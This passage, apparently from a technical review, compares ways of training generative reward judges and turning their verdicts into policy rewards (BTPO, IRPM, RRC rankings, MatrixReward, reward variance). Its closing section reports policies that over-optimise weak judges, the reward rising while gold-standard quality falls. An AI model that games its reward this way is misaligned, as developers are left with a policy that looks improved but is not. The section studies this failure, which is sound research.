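The training pairs are also fairly easy. Whitehouse and colleagues used 22,000 synthetic pairs. For 17,000 of them, a language model altered the user's instruction, and its answer to the altered version became the rejected response. In the other 5,000, the rejected response is a wrong solution to a maths problem. A judge can rank many of the 17,000 pairs correctly by detecting that one answer is slightly off topic. It is therefore trained less on separating two competent answers, which is mostly what it would have to do in a GRPO group.

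### Averaging over traces inside the Bradley-Terry model

In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) object that such rules treat a preference like the right answer to a maths problem. In their method, BTPO, they keep the Bradley-Terry model and work out what it implies for a judge that reasons before judging.

The judge first writes a trace evaluating one response. The code then adds a question such as "Is this response good?" and reads the probability of "Yes" from the logits. The judge generates no more text after the question, so the score can't be affected by a badly formatted answer.

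The preference data show which response won, but not what reasoning a judge should have written. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the trace as an unobserved variable and average over all the traces the judge might write. If $p(\text{Yes} \mid y, z)$ is the probability of "Yes" for response $y$ after trace $z$, the average is

$$\bar p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,p(\text{Yes} \mid y, z)\,\big]$$

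and the predicted preference is one response's average over the sum of both:

$$P(y_+ \succ y_-) = \frac{\bar p(y_+)}{\bar p(y_+) + \bar p(y_-)}$$

If the preferred response averages 0.6 and the rejected one 0.4, the model predicts that people will choose the first 60% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of this prediction, as in ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Writing $\bar p_+$ and $\bar p_-$ for the two averages, it is

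$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \bar p_+ + \log(\bar p_+ + \bar p_-)$$

Standard reinforcement learning can't minimise this directly. It maximises an average reward, which a developer can estimate by sampling traces and averaging their rewards. Here the averages are inside logarithms, and the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. If two traces give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mean probability is 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69, but the logarithms of the two probabilities average −1.20.

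In other problems, developers get around this by optimising the average of the logarithms, which by Jensen's inequality is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average. In this loss, however, the two logarithms have opposite signs. Substituting this bound for both would raise the first term and lower the second, so the result could be higher or lower than the true loss, and reducing it might not reduce the true loss.

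Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient instead. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\frac{\bar p_-}{\bar p_+ + \bar p_-}\,\big(\nabla \log \bar p_+ - \nabla \log \bar p_-\big)$$

The fraction in front is the probability that the judge currently gives to the wrong order. It makes training concentrate on the pairs that the judge gets wrong or is unsure about. (The published formula for estimating it has the preferred response's total on top, which must be a misprint, since the derivation requires the rejected one's.)

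Each of the remaining terms can be estimated from $n$ sampled traces. If $p_i$ is the "Yes" probability after trace $z_i$,

$$\nabla \log \bar p \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i \big(\nabla \log p(\text{Yes} \mid y, z_i) + \nabla \log p(z_i \mid y)\big), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

The first part in brackets changes the score the judge gives after a trace, and the second changes how likely the judge is to write that trace. Both have the weight $\omega_i$, the trace's share of the total for its response.

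Suppose the judge writes two traces for each response in a pair, with "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for the preferred response and 0.7 and 0.1 for the rejected one. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the weight on the pair is 0.4. Multiplying this weight by each trace's share gives the strength of the update for that trace.

| Trace | Probability of "Yes" | Share of the total | Strength of the update |
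|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, first | 0.9 | 0.75 | +0.30 |
| Preferred response, second | 0.3 | 0.25 | +0.10 |
| Rejected response, first | 0.7 | 0.875 | −0.35 |
| Rejected response, second | 0.1 | 0.125 | −0.05 |

The largest change affects the trace that praised the rejected response, which the judge becomes less likely to write and less likely to follow with "Yes". The weight would have been only 0.1 if the averages had been 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.6 if they had been 0.4 and 0.6.

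Unlike this derivation, the code updates the traces with GRPO, using their shares as rewards. GRPO subtracts the mean share, which is reasonable because it turns the small push towards the preferred response's doubtful trace into a push away from it. But if GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each response's shares, then shares of 0.51 and 0.49 move the traces as strongly as shares of 0.75 and 0.25.

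### What score does BTPO produce?

The predicted preference can be rewritten in the usual Bradley-Terry form:

$$\frac{\bar p_+}{\bar p_+ + \bar p_-} = \sigma(\log \bar p_+ - \log \bar p_-)$$

The score is therefore $\log \bar p(y)$, the logarithm of the mean "Yes" probability, and it can't exceed 0. If a response averages 0.5, the predicted probability that another response beats it can't exceed about 0.67, even if the other response averages 1. A predicted preference of 95% requires the weaker response to average about 0.05 or less. Training therefore makes "Yes" rare for the kinds of response people usually reject, which partly solves the problem that an untrained judge outputs "Yes" for any competent answer.

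In principle, this score reflects the margin between two responses as well as their order. If the labels come from individual annotators, the loss is lowest when the predicted preference for a response equals the share of annotators who prefer it, as it is for a judge trained to predict the label directly. A developer who wants those margins in GRPO should use the logarithm of the average as the reward, because the average itself spaces the responses differently.

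| Mean probability of "Yes" | Logarithm | Advantage from the logarithm | Advantage from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.22 | 1.34 | 1.59 |
| 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.45 | −0.65 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −1.34 | −1.03 |

The logarithm makes scores too sensitive to a single trace when the judge samples few traces and each gives "Yes" a probability near 0 or 1. With four traces at 0.99 or 0.01, a response scores −4.6 with no "Yes", −1.4 with one, and about 0 with four. The first "Yes" adds more than twice as much as the other three together, so one chance "Yes" could dominate the scores in a group.

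### How well BTPO picks the better response

Feng and colleagues trained four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on three sets of 14,000 to 20,000 pairs, one for helpfulness and harmlessness, one for instruction following and one for mathematics. They sampled four traces per response in training but used a single greedy trace in the tests. The table shows the percentage of test pairs each method ordered correctly. "Label reward" means GRPO with a reward for matching the human label, and its pointwise version corresponds to the rule in *J1*.

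| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: helpful, harmless | Instructions | Maths | Llama-3.1-8B: helpful, harmless | Instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley-Terry model | 67.9 | 58.7 | 84.5 | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| *GRAM* | 68.7 | 50.2 | 81.0 | 67.1 | 50.0 | 71.9 |
| Label reward, pairwise | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Label reward, pointwise | 59.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 | 58.7 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
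| BTPO | 70.4 | 60.1 | 87.6 | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

The main text gives BTPO's results for Qwen2.5-7B as 70.4, 61.4 and 85.4, but the appendix gives the 70.4, 60.1 and 87.6 shown here. BTPO leads with either set of results. The appendix also lists 61.4 and 85.4 as results for two other models, so someone probably copied them from the wrong rows.

The comparison with the scalar model is the most informative. BTPO scored higher than the scalar model in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 9.1 points. The test sets have about 800 to 1,000 pairs, so some of the smaller leads could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead in all 12.

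The near-chance results for label rewards are harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues attribute them to the missing preference model. But they started from small models without first fine-tuning them on the output format, and they raised any accuracy below 50% to 50%, noting that formatting errors usually caused such results. BTPO avoids these errors by design. Feng and colleagues also tested RM-R1, a published judge that had already been fine-tuned, and it did no better (62.7, 52.2 and 55.0). Still, Song and colleagues got good results from Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that also checks only order, so rewards of this kind can work.

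The ablations, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, separate the contributions of the weight and the trace.

| Version | Helpful, harmless | Instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Scalar model that also reads untrained traces | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| BTPO without the weight on misjudged pairs | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| BTPO | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |

Giving the scalar model traces from the untrained Llama hardly helped, so the benefit comes from training the judge to write better traces. Removing the weight lowered the mathematics score by 19.5 points. Without it, the loss is $-\log \bar p_+ + \log \bar p_-$, which keeps falling as the rejected response's average approaches zero. Training therefore pushes just as hard on pairs the judge already orders correctly as on those it gets wrong.

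Feng and colleagues did not train a policy with BTPO. They tested only whether the judge picks the right winner, so only the derivation supports BTPO's margins.

### Comparing groups of scores

Song and colleagues' method, IRPM, also starts from Bradley-Terry, but its judge writes a critique and then a score from 0 to 10, such as 7.5. During training, the judge produces four critiques and scores for the preferred response and four for the rejected one. Comparing every score in one group with every score in the other gives an estimate of the preference:

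$$\hat P(y_+ \succ y_-) = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\sigma(s_i^+ - s_j^-)$$

The average is not inside a logarithm, so ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise it. The natural reward for one score is its average over the other group, which for a preferred response is $\frac{1}{G}\sum_j \sigma(s_i^+ - s_j^-)$. When Song and colleagues tried this, the scores for the same response spread further apart until optimisation became unstable and training collapsed.

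The next table shows why. It lists four scores for a preferred response when the rejected response always gets a 3. The last two columns use the simpler rule that Song and colleagues adopted, which gives 1 if a score is above the other group's mean and −1 otherwise.

| Score | Soft reward | Advantage | Simple reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.982 | −1.53 | 1 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 0.989 | −0.20 | 1 | 0 |
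| 8.0 | 0.993 | 0.62 | 1 | 0 |
| 8.5 | 0.996 | 1.11 | 1 | 0 |

All four scores put the preferred response well ahead. The soft rewards differ by at most 0.014, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so it pushes the judge towards 8.5 as strongly as if the differences were large. The next round pushes it higher. With the simple rule, all four scores get the same reward, so GRPO leaves the judge unchanged.

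Song and colleagues blame both the soft reward, which is always higher for a wider gap, and GRPO's normalisation. The normalisation seems to cause much of the problem. Without its division step, updates would shrink as the gap grew, much as BTPO's weight shrinks them. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so it would be an obvious method to try with the soft reward, but Song and colleagues report only standard GRPO.

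The simple rule also assigns credit better than the joint reward in *J1*. Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5, with a mean of 6.5, and the rejected one gets 7, 6, 5 and 4, with a mean of 5.5. The rule gives a reward of −1 only to the preferred response's 5 and the rejected response's 7, because these are on the wrong side of the other response's mean.

### IRPM's accuracy and cost

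Song and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 21,000 human preferences from HelpSteer3. The table shows the percentage of pairs each version ranked correctly.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley-Terry model | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Pairwise judge | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

IRPM nearly matched the pairwise judge on average. The pairwise judge did better on RM-Bench, perhaps because seeing both texts at once makes small differences easier to spot. IRPM led on JudgeBench, but that benchmark has only 350 pairs, so the lead could be due to chance. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model and equal numbers of training samples, the pairwise judge led by 0.9 to 1.9 points.

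Pointwise scores still tie, even with decimals. The 32-billion-parameter judge gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging eight scores for each response cut this to 0.47% and raised accuracy over four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%. Ties count as half correct, so breaking them could add at most 3.9 of the 4.2 points gained. Averaging must therefore also have corrected some pairs that single scores had ranked wrongly. It helped this judge more than it helped DeepSeek-GRM.

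The critique seems to determine the score much as a trace determines a verdict. When GPT-5 read only the critiques and guessed the scores, its guesses correlated at 0.89 with the real scores. But unlike a choice between "A" and "B", a score from 0 to 10 can reflect a critique that describes a response as good with minor flaws.

The time savings come when the judge is in use. The next table compares each reward model's training time, the policy's training time with that model, and the scoring time per step. RM-R1 is the pairwise judge here.

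| Reward model | Training the reward model (hours) | Training the policy (hours) | Scoring (seconds per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley-Terry model | 21 | 38 | 133 |
| RM-R1 | 60 | 108 | 560 |
| IRPM | 82 | 47 | 210 |

IRPM took 129 hours in total, compared with 168 for RM-R1 and 59 for the scalar model. Its advantage over RM-R1 should grow if a developer reuses the judge for several policies. Song and colleagues also report that IRPM made a quarter as many judgments as RRM, another pairwise judge. RRM made 32 comparisons for each group of eight responses, though comparing every pair once would have taken only 28.

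Training Qwen2.5-7B with IRPM as the reward model raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, from 47.9% to 54.0%. This was a larger gain than it made with RRM or the scalar model Skywork. When the reward was the average of four IRPM scores, accuracy reached 56.6%, which was also higher than with RM-R1. These results show that the scores can train a policy, but they don't isolate the effect of the scoring method, because the published reward models had different training data. The results also reveal little about margins between open-ended responses, because MMLU-Pro questions have a right answer.

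### The same problem with images

Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, encountered the same instability while training a 9-billion-parameter judge for generated and edited images. For each image, the judge writes a checklist of requirements, marks each one as met or not, summarises the results and gives a score from 0 to 10. The team first fine-tuned it on about 48,000 examples with checklists and scores that human experts had helped to calibrate, then trained it on about 4,000 preference pairs.

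A soft Bradley-Terry reward pushed the scores for preferred images towards the top of the scale and those for rejected images towards the bottom, an effect the team calls score polarization. It resembles the saturation of verdict probabilities, but is caused by the reward instead of the reasoning trace.

Their solution is almost the same as Song and colleagues' simple rule. A score earns a reward of 1 if it beats the other group's mean by a fixed margin $m$, and 0 otherwise. For a preferred image,

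$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\big[s_i^+ - \operatorname{mean}(s^-) > m\big]$$

Once a score clears the margin, a larger gap adds no reward. The margin was 0 for edited images and 0.05 on a normalised scale for generated ones, where more pairs were nearly tied. The team computes advantages over both groups together, while Song and colleagues normalise each group separately.

Most of the judge's gain in accuracy came from the first stage, fine-tuning. On GenAI-T2I, a benchmark of generated images, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 58.9% to 70.1%, and training on preference pairs added 1.1 points. These figures leave out tied pairs. When ties count as half correct, preference training added 0.7 points. It helped more with edited images, raising accuracy from 53.0% to 58.2% on one benchmark.

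The scores also worked as rewards when the team used them to train three image generators and five image editors, improving nearly every benchmark result. With one editor, they compared their judge with EditScore, a reward model eight times as large. By step 300, the spread of rewards within a group had fallen by 15% with their judge and by 51% with EditScore, but the two trained editors were almost equally good. Keeping a wider spread seems to have made little difference, perhaps because GRPO rescales the rewards. Bai and colleagues don't report training a generator with the polarized judge, so their results don't show how much harm polarization does.

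### Do the trained scores contain margins?

Rewarding a judge only for putting responses in the right order still affects the gaps between its scores, because the scores vary from trace to trace. If they have a standard deviation of 1, two responses whose average scores differ by 0.5 come out in the right order 64% of the time, and two whose averages differ by 2 do so 92% of the time. Widening the gap can therefore increase the judge's average reward. But this is true whether one response is slightly better or much better than the other, so the final gaps needn't match the differences in quality.

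Song and colleagues set margins directly from the strength that annotators gave each preference. If the preferred response is rated "better", its scores only have to exceed the other group's mean. If it is rated "much better", they have to exceed that mean by more than one point. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, this raised average accuracy from 72.9% to 74.0%. The method sets a minimum gap for strong preferences but no maximum for weaker ones.

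They also removed every pair in which the two responses were about equal or one was only slightly better, and accuracy rose by 2.2 points. That makes sense if the labels on close pairs are noisy. But a policy's responses to the same prompt are often close in quality, and this judge hasn't been trained on how small the gap between their scores should be.

The image judge was trained on calibrated scores before preference pairs, so its margins have a different source. The rule used in the later training mainly has to preserve that scale. Among the judges trained only on preferences, BTPO's has the strongest theoretical basis for producing meaningful margins, because its loss depends on the size of each gap as well as its direction.

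All of these teams measured how often the judge orders a pair correctly, which doesn't test the margin between its scores. A developer could test the margin with HelpSteer3 by scoring held-out pairs, including the close ones, and checking whether it grows as the annotators' rating goes from "slightly better" to "better" to "much better".

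## Which way of scoring trains the better policy?

Most of these studies measure how well a judge orders pairs, but a developer needs to know which rewards produce the best policy. Wang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison in *RRC* by training policies on several kinds of reward from the same judges.

The team trained a scalar model and a judge from each of two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the 40,500 preference pairs in HelpSteer3. They also trained the judges, but not the scalar models, on the annotators' written feedback. For the policies, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 6,000 examples, then trained each with GRPO on 7,500 prompts, sampling eight responses per prompt. In one setting the policy reasoned before answering, and in the other it answered directly. The reward models received only the final answer in both settings.

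AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) and Arena-Hard v2 (500 harder ones) measure how often a policy's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model, with GPT-5 as the final evaluator. WildBench (1,024 prompts) scores each answer separately. MMLU-Redux and MATH-500 have known correct answers, so they need no judge. The table shows results for the Llama policy that reasons first, trained with the 8-billion-parameter reward models.

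| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Verdict probability after reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Verdict probability, reasoning removed | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 | – |
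| Self-competitive ranking | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Anchor-guided ranking | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| Self-competitive, 8 votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 | 15.2 |
| Anchor-guided, 8 votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

Both rankings beat the other three rewards on every benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, a single policy's win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, so the 0.7-point gap between the two rankings means little. Even self-competitive ranking's 2.9-point lead over the verdict probability could be chance if it were the only evidence.

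The experiments covered six combinations of policy, judge size and reasoning setting. With one vote per comparison, the two rankings beat the verdict probability in 59 of 60 benchmark results, and their lead on AlpacaEval 2 averaged about 4 points. The 60 results come from only 18 trained policies, so they are far from independent, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Taking eight votes instead of one added another 1.2 points on average.

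On MMLU-Redux, the policies trained with the scalar model or the verdict probability fell below their starting score of 55.4, while those trained with single-vote rankings stayed close to it. The policies trained with rankings therefore lead on this benchmark mostly because they kept knowledge that the others lost.

Removing the judge's reasoning made no consistent difference. Across the six combinations, it raised 16 of 30 results and lowered 13. This counts against the view that saturation is the main problem with verdict probabilities, because the probabilities should be more spread out when the judge answers directly. The direct judge may have lost as much in accuracy as it gained in spread, but the team reports neither figure for it. This judge also seems to have lacked the pre-training stage that gave *GRAM* most of its advantage over a plain judge, so the test may underestimate how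 well direct answers can work.

Training with anchor-guided ranking took less time than with self-competitive ranking, although it made 64 comparisons per group instead of 28. This is probably because the team ran the judge alongside the policy. The judge can compare a response with the anchors as soon as the policy finishes writing it, while comparisons within the group have to wait for the slower responses.

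The separate reward for correct formatting may confound the comparison. The verdict probability ranges from 0 to 1 and the self-competitive reward only from 0 to 0.7, so formatting has a different weight relative to quality in the two runs. But only policies that reason first received the formatting reward, and training on rankings also gave higher scores when the policy answered directly (34.6 and 35.2 against 32.3 on AlpacaEval 2 with the larger judges).

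Other weaknesses are harder to rule out. All the policies are small, the results come from one research group, and the group doesn't report repeated training runs. It also chose each policy's checkpoint using AlpacaEval 2's own protocol, which probably inflates every method's score on that benchmark.

### More calls or more opponents?

The verdict probability takes eight judge calls for a group of eight responses, far fewer than either ranking. To find out whether the rankings train better policies only because they use more computation, Wang and colleagues tested the verdict probability with extra calls. The test used the 3-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy that reasons first.

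| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict probability, one call per response | 31.4 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Extra calls, majority vote | 32.8 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 45.2 |
| Extra calls, averaged probabilities | 30.1 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Self-competitive ranking | 36.4 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Anchor-guided ranking | 35.8 | 56.8 | 55.0 | 46.4 |

The extra calls closed little of the gap, so computation alone doesn't explain the rankings' lead. (The match can't be exact for both rankings, since one uses 28 calls per group and the other 64, and the team doesn't say which it matched.)

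However, the test doesn't show that verdicts make better rewards than probabilities, because the rankings also give each response seven or eight opponents. Wang and colleagues define the probability reward with a single reference response, the policy's greedy output, and mention no others in this test, so the extra calls most likely repeated the same comparison. Repeated calls can't help when the judge's traces all agree, whereas eight different opponents allow nine win counts.

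A short calculation suggests that the opponents matter much more than the choice between verdicts and probabilities. Suppose a saturated judge gives every win a probability of 0.99 and every loss 0.01. If a response beats $w$ of $n$ anchors, its average probability is

$$\bar r = \frac{0.99\,w + 0.01\,(n-w)}{n} = 0.01 + 0.98\,\frac{w}{n}$$

Averaging the saturated probabilities over the anchors gives the win count multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. GRPO cancels both constants, so the advantages would be exactly the same as from counting wins. If real judges are nearly this saturated, most of the gain in the table must come from having more opponents.

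Counting wins still has the small advantage that GRPO has no tiny differences to magnify when responses tie. Vote shares have the same advantage over mean probabilities, which may be why averaged probabilities did worse here than a majority vote, although averaging should preserve more information when the traces disagree. The 2.7-point difference on AlpacaEval 2 is also small enough to be chance.

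The missing control is a policy trained on probabilities averaged over the same anchors. With a saturated judge, whose probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, this policy should match one trained with anchor-guided ranking. It might do better with a judge that answers directly and gives more varied probabilities, because averaging them would preserve the difference between narrow and wide wins, which is lost when wins are only counted.

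### Comparing responses or rating them

Shen and colleagues independently tested self-competitive ranking as a baseline for their own method, MatrixReward. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,560 prompts. As the judge, they prompted a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, without training it further.

MatrixReward uses a language model to write three to five criteria for each prompt and rate the importance of each from 1 to 3. The judge compares every pair of responses on each criterion separately, which gives response $i$ a win rate $M_{ik}$ on criterion $k$. A criterion gets more weight if it was rated more important, and also if its win rates vary widely within the group and don't repeat the pattern of another criterion.

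The weighted win rates place each response at a point in a space with one dimension per criterion. The method marks two more points, one with the group's best result on every criterion and one with its worst. If $D_i^+$ and $D_i^-$ are a response's distances from the best and worst points, its reward is

$$r_i = \frac{D_i^-}{D_i^+ + D_i^-}$$

In one of the paper's examples, the policy writes eight love poems and the judge compares them on four criteria. The top poem lies 0.013 from the best point and 0.232 from the worst, so its reward is about 0.95. The bottom poem gets 0.07.

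| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatrixReward | 85.35 | 41.23 | 61.83 | 63.66 | 63.02 |
| Self-competitive ranking | 83.60 | 39.98 | 60.59 | 63.00 | 61.79 |
| MatrixReward from pointwise scores | 72.33 | 36.91 | 60.40 | 61.81 | 57.86 |
| One pointwise score | 63.85 | 33.08 | 60.16 | 61.98 | 54.77 |

MatrixReward's lead of 1.23 points over self-competitive ranking is weak evidence for the more complicated method. MatrixReward took 112 judge calls per group, compared with 28 for self-competitive ranking, and used more than three times as many tokens. Asking for all the criteria in a single call reduced the calls to 28 but cut the lead to 0.44 points. The result also depends on details of the formula. Shen and colleagues tried ten other ways of weighting and combining the same kind of win rates, and eight scored below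 self-competitive ranking. A plain weighted average scored 59.83. The paper describes no separate validation set for choosing among the versions, so the winning formula may be partly overfitted to these four benchmarks.

The comparison with pointwise scores is more informative. The third row uses the same criteria and formula as the first, but the judge rates each response on its own instead of comparing it with the others. The average falls by 5.16 points. The gap was larger with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, where self-competitive ranking averaged 48.04 and a single pointwise score averaged 38.28.

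Part of this gap may come from the evaluation. Switching to pointwise scores lowered results by 13 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard v2, which both compare answers head to head, but by less than 2 points on each of the other two benchmarks. The judge that supplied the rewards also evaluated the policies. A policy trained to win that judge's comparisons should do especially well when the same judge compares its answers with another model's.

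Shen and colleagues also trained policies on pointwise scores with variants of GRPO. Replacing the scores with their ranks gave an average of 53.53, no better than the 54.77 for the scores themselves, so the even spacing of ranks is probably not why rankings from comparisons work. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, scored 52.87, and it also did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-7B (35.72 against 38.28). These results are mild evidence against dropping the division to deal with near-ties, though the Dr. GRPO runs also changed how the loss treats long responses and removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

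Shen and colleagues did not train a policy on verdict probabilities, so their experiments say nothing about whether a ranking beats a probability.

### Results with simpler conversions

A saturated probability can still train a policy fairly well. In *GRAM-R2*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), from the same research group as *RRC*, built a reasoning judge with few human explanations. They trained one model on HelpSteer3 to explain labelled preferences, and it wrote explanations for a million labelled pairs. The judge learned from these. Then, in each of three rounds, it labelled 750,000 new pairs and trained on the 500,000 it was most confident about, again with generated explanations.

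The team's reward was the judge's probability that a response beats the policy's greedy output, the conversion that *RRC* later criticised. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), GRPO's predecessor. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench and the win rate of the policy trained with it. The win rates are corrected for length, and the policy's win rate before training was 3.08%.

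| Reward model | RM-Bench accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| *GRAM-R2* | 85.7 | 13.80 |
| Judge trained on labels only | 79.2 | 10.24 |
| Scalar model trained on the same labels | 76.0 | 7.36 |
| Skywork scalar model | 70.1 | 8.03 |
| *GRAM* (8 billion parameters) | 68.3 | 10.96 |

The reasoning judge trained the best policy, so any saturation of its probabilities did not cancel its advantage. Its extra training data may explain its lead over the other judges, but the result still shows that this way of converting judgments into rewards can work.

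The training algorithm may have helped. The team standardised each reward against the 1,000 most recent ones, which came from many different prompts, while GRPO standardises within a group of responses to the same prompt. Suppose half of those recent rewards are 0.99 and half are 0.01, so their standard deviation is 0.49. After standardising, rewards of 0.9990 and 0.9985 for the same prompt are only about 0.001 apart, and the difference has almost no effect. GRPO would have turned it into a full-sized update. Standardising over many prompts loses the comparison within a group, but PPO's critic estimates the reward to expect for each prompt.

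For some tasks, converting judgments into rewards is trivial. In *SHE*, Jiao, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 42-billion-parameter model for the Chinese shopping site Taobao to decide whether a product matches a search query. The policy writes its assessment in five steps. A 13-billion-parameter judge reasons about the first two and marks each as correct, which earns 0.2 points, or incorrect, which earns none. Human labels determine whether the next two steps are correct, and a correct final decision earns one point.

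In a separate comparison on about 13,000 examples, ordinary GRPO reached a macro F1 (the average across relevance classes of a score combining precision and recall) of 77.04. Adding a scalar reward model raised it to 77.31, and adding a generative judge raised it to 77.66. These differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance. The task also has a correct final answer, so a judge can add much less than in open-ended chat.

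### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse policy

In the *GRAM-R2* results, *GRAM* picked the better response on RM-Bench less often than either scalar model, yet it trained a better policy than both. This mismatch may arise partly because RM-Bench tests reward models on other prompts, with responses from models other than the policy. But Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even accuracy on the policy's own responses is an incomplete guide to how well a reward model trains the policy.

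The missing quantity is reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model places the responses that the policy is likely to give:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two responses drawn independently from the policy $\pi_\theta$. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so a reward model can order every pair correctly and still have a variance close to zero.

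Low variance slows training because the policy's average reward barely changes when it shifts probability from one likely response to another. The slope that training follows is then nearly flat. The slope could in principle steepen quickly once training starts, but Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't. If $V$ is the variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

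$$V^{-1/3}$$

This holds for the true quality of the responses as well as for the reward that the model assigns.

Consider four equally likely responses, listed from best to worst, and two reward models.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Pairs ordered correctly | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 6 of 6 | 0.0001 |
| Less accurate model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 5 of 6 | 0.092 |

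The variance differs by a factor of about 735, so the lower limit on training time is about nine times as high for the accurate model. A second theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve true quality arbitrarily slowly compared with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The proof assumes a simplified policy with one adjustable number for every possible response.

The same reward model can also suit one policy and not another. A judge that compares every response with a mediocre reference may separate a weak policy's responses well but give nearly all of a strong policy's responses a 0.99 probability of being better than the reference. A benchmark that tests the judge without the policy can't detect this.

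The theorems describe training on exact gradients, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation within each group. That division would scale up the accurate model's gaps of 0.01 to match larger gaps, so low variance would do no harm if the rewards contained no noise. Judges do produce noise, so under GRPO low variance mostly causes wasted or misdirected updates instead of slow ones. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory. In some of them, a substitute reward with higher variance trained a better policy than the true reward did.

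This helps explain why adding opponents works. A policy's rewards have almost no variance when its responses are compared with a single reference that they usually beat. The rewards vary more when the same responses are compared with eight anchors of differing quality, because some responses win more comparisons than others.

### Policies that exploit the judge

A reward with plenty of variance also makes it easier for the policy to find the judge's mistakes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its 0 to 9 ratings of responses. They then trained policies on the small judges' scores and used the gold standard to check whether a rising reward meant improvement by that standard.

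Some judges learned to output the rating directly. Others first learned to imitate the gold standard's reasoning as well as its rating, then trained with GRPO on a reward that shrinks with the squared error:

$$R = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

Here $\hat s$ is the judge's rating and $s$ is the gold standard's. An error of one point lowers the reward by about 0.01 and an error of three points lowers it by 0.11, so this reward trains the judge to learn how far apart responses are as well as which is better. In policy training, the reward was the judge's expected rating.

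After this training, reasoning and direct judges agreed with the gold standard almost equally well on a fixed test set, but they produced very different policies. With direct judges, even one with 14 billion parameters, the training reward kept rising while the gold standard's ratings began to fall, which is known as over-optimisation or reward hacking. But a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge received very high ratings from the gold standard.

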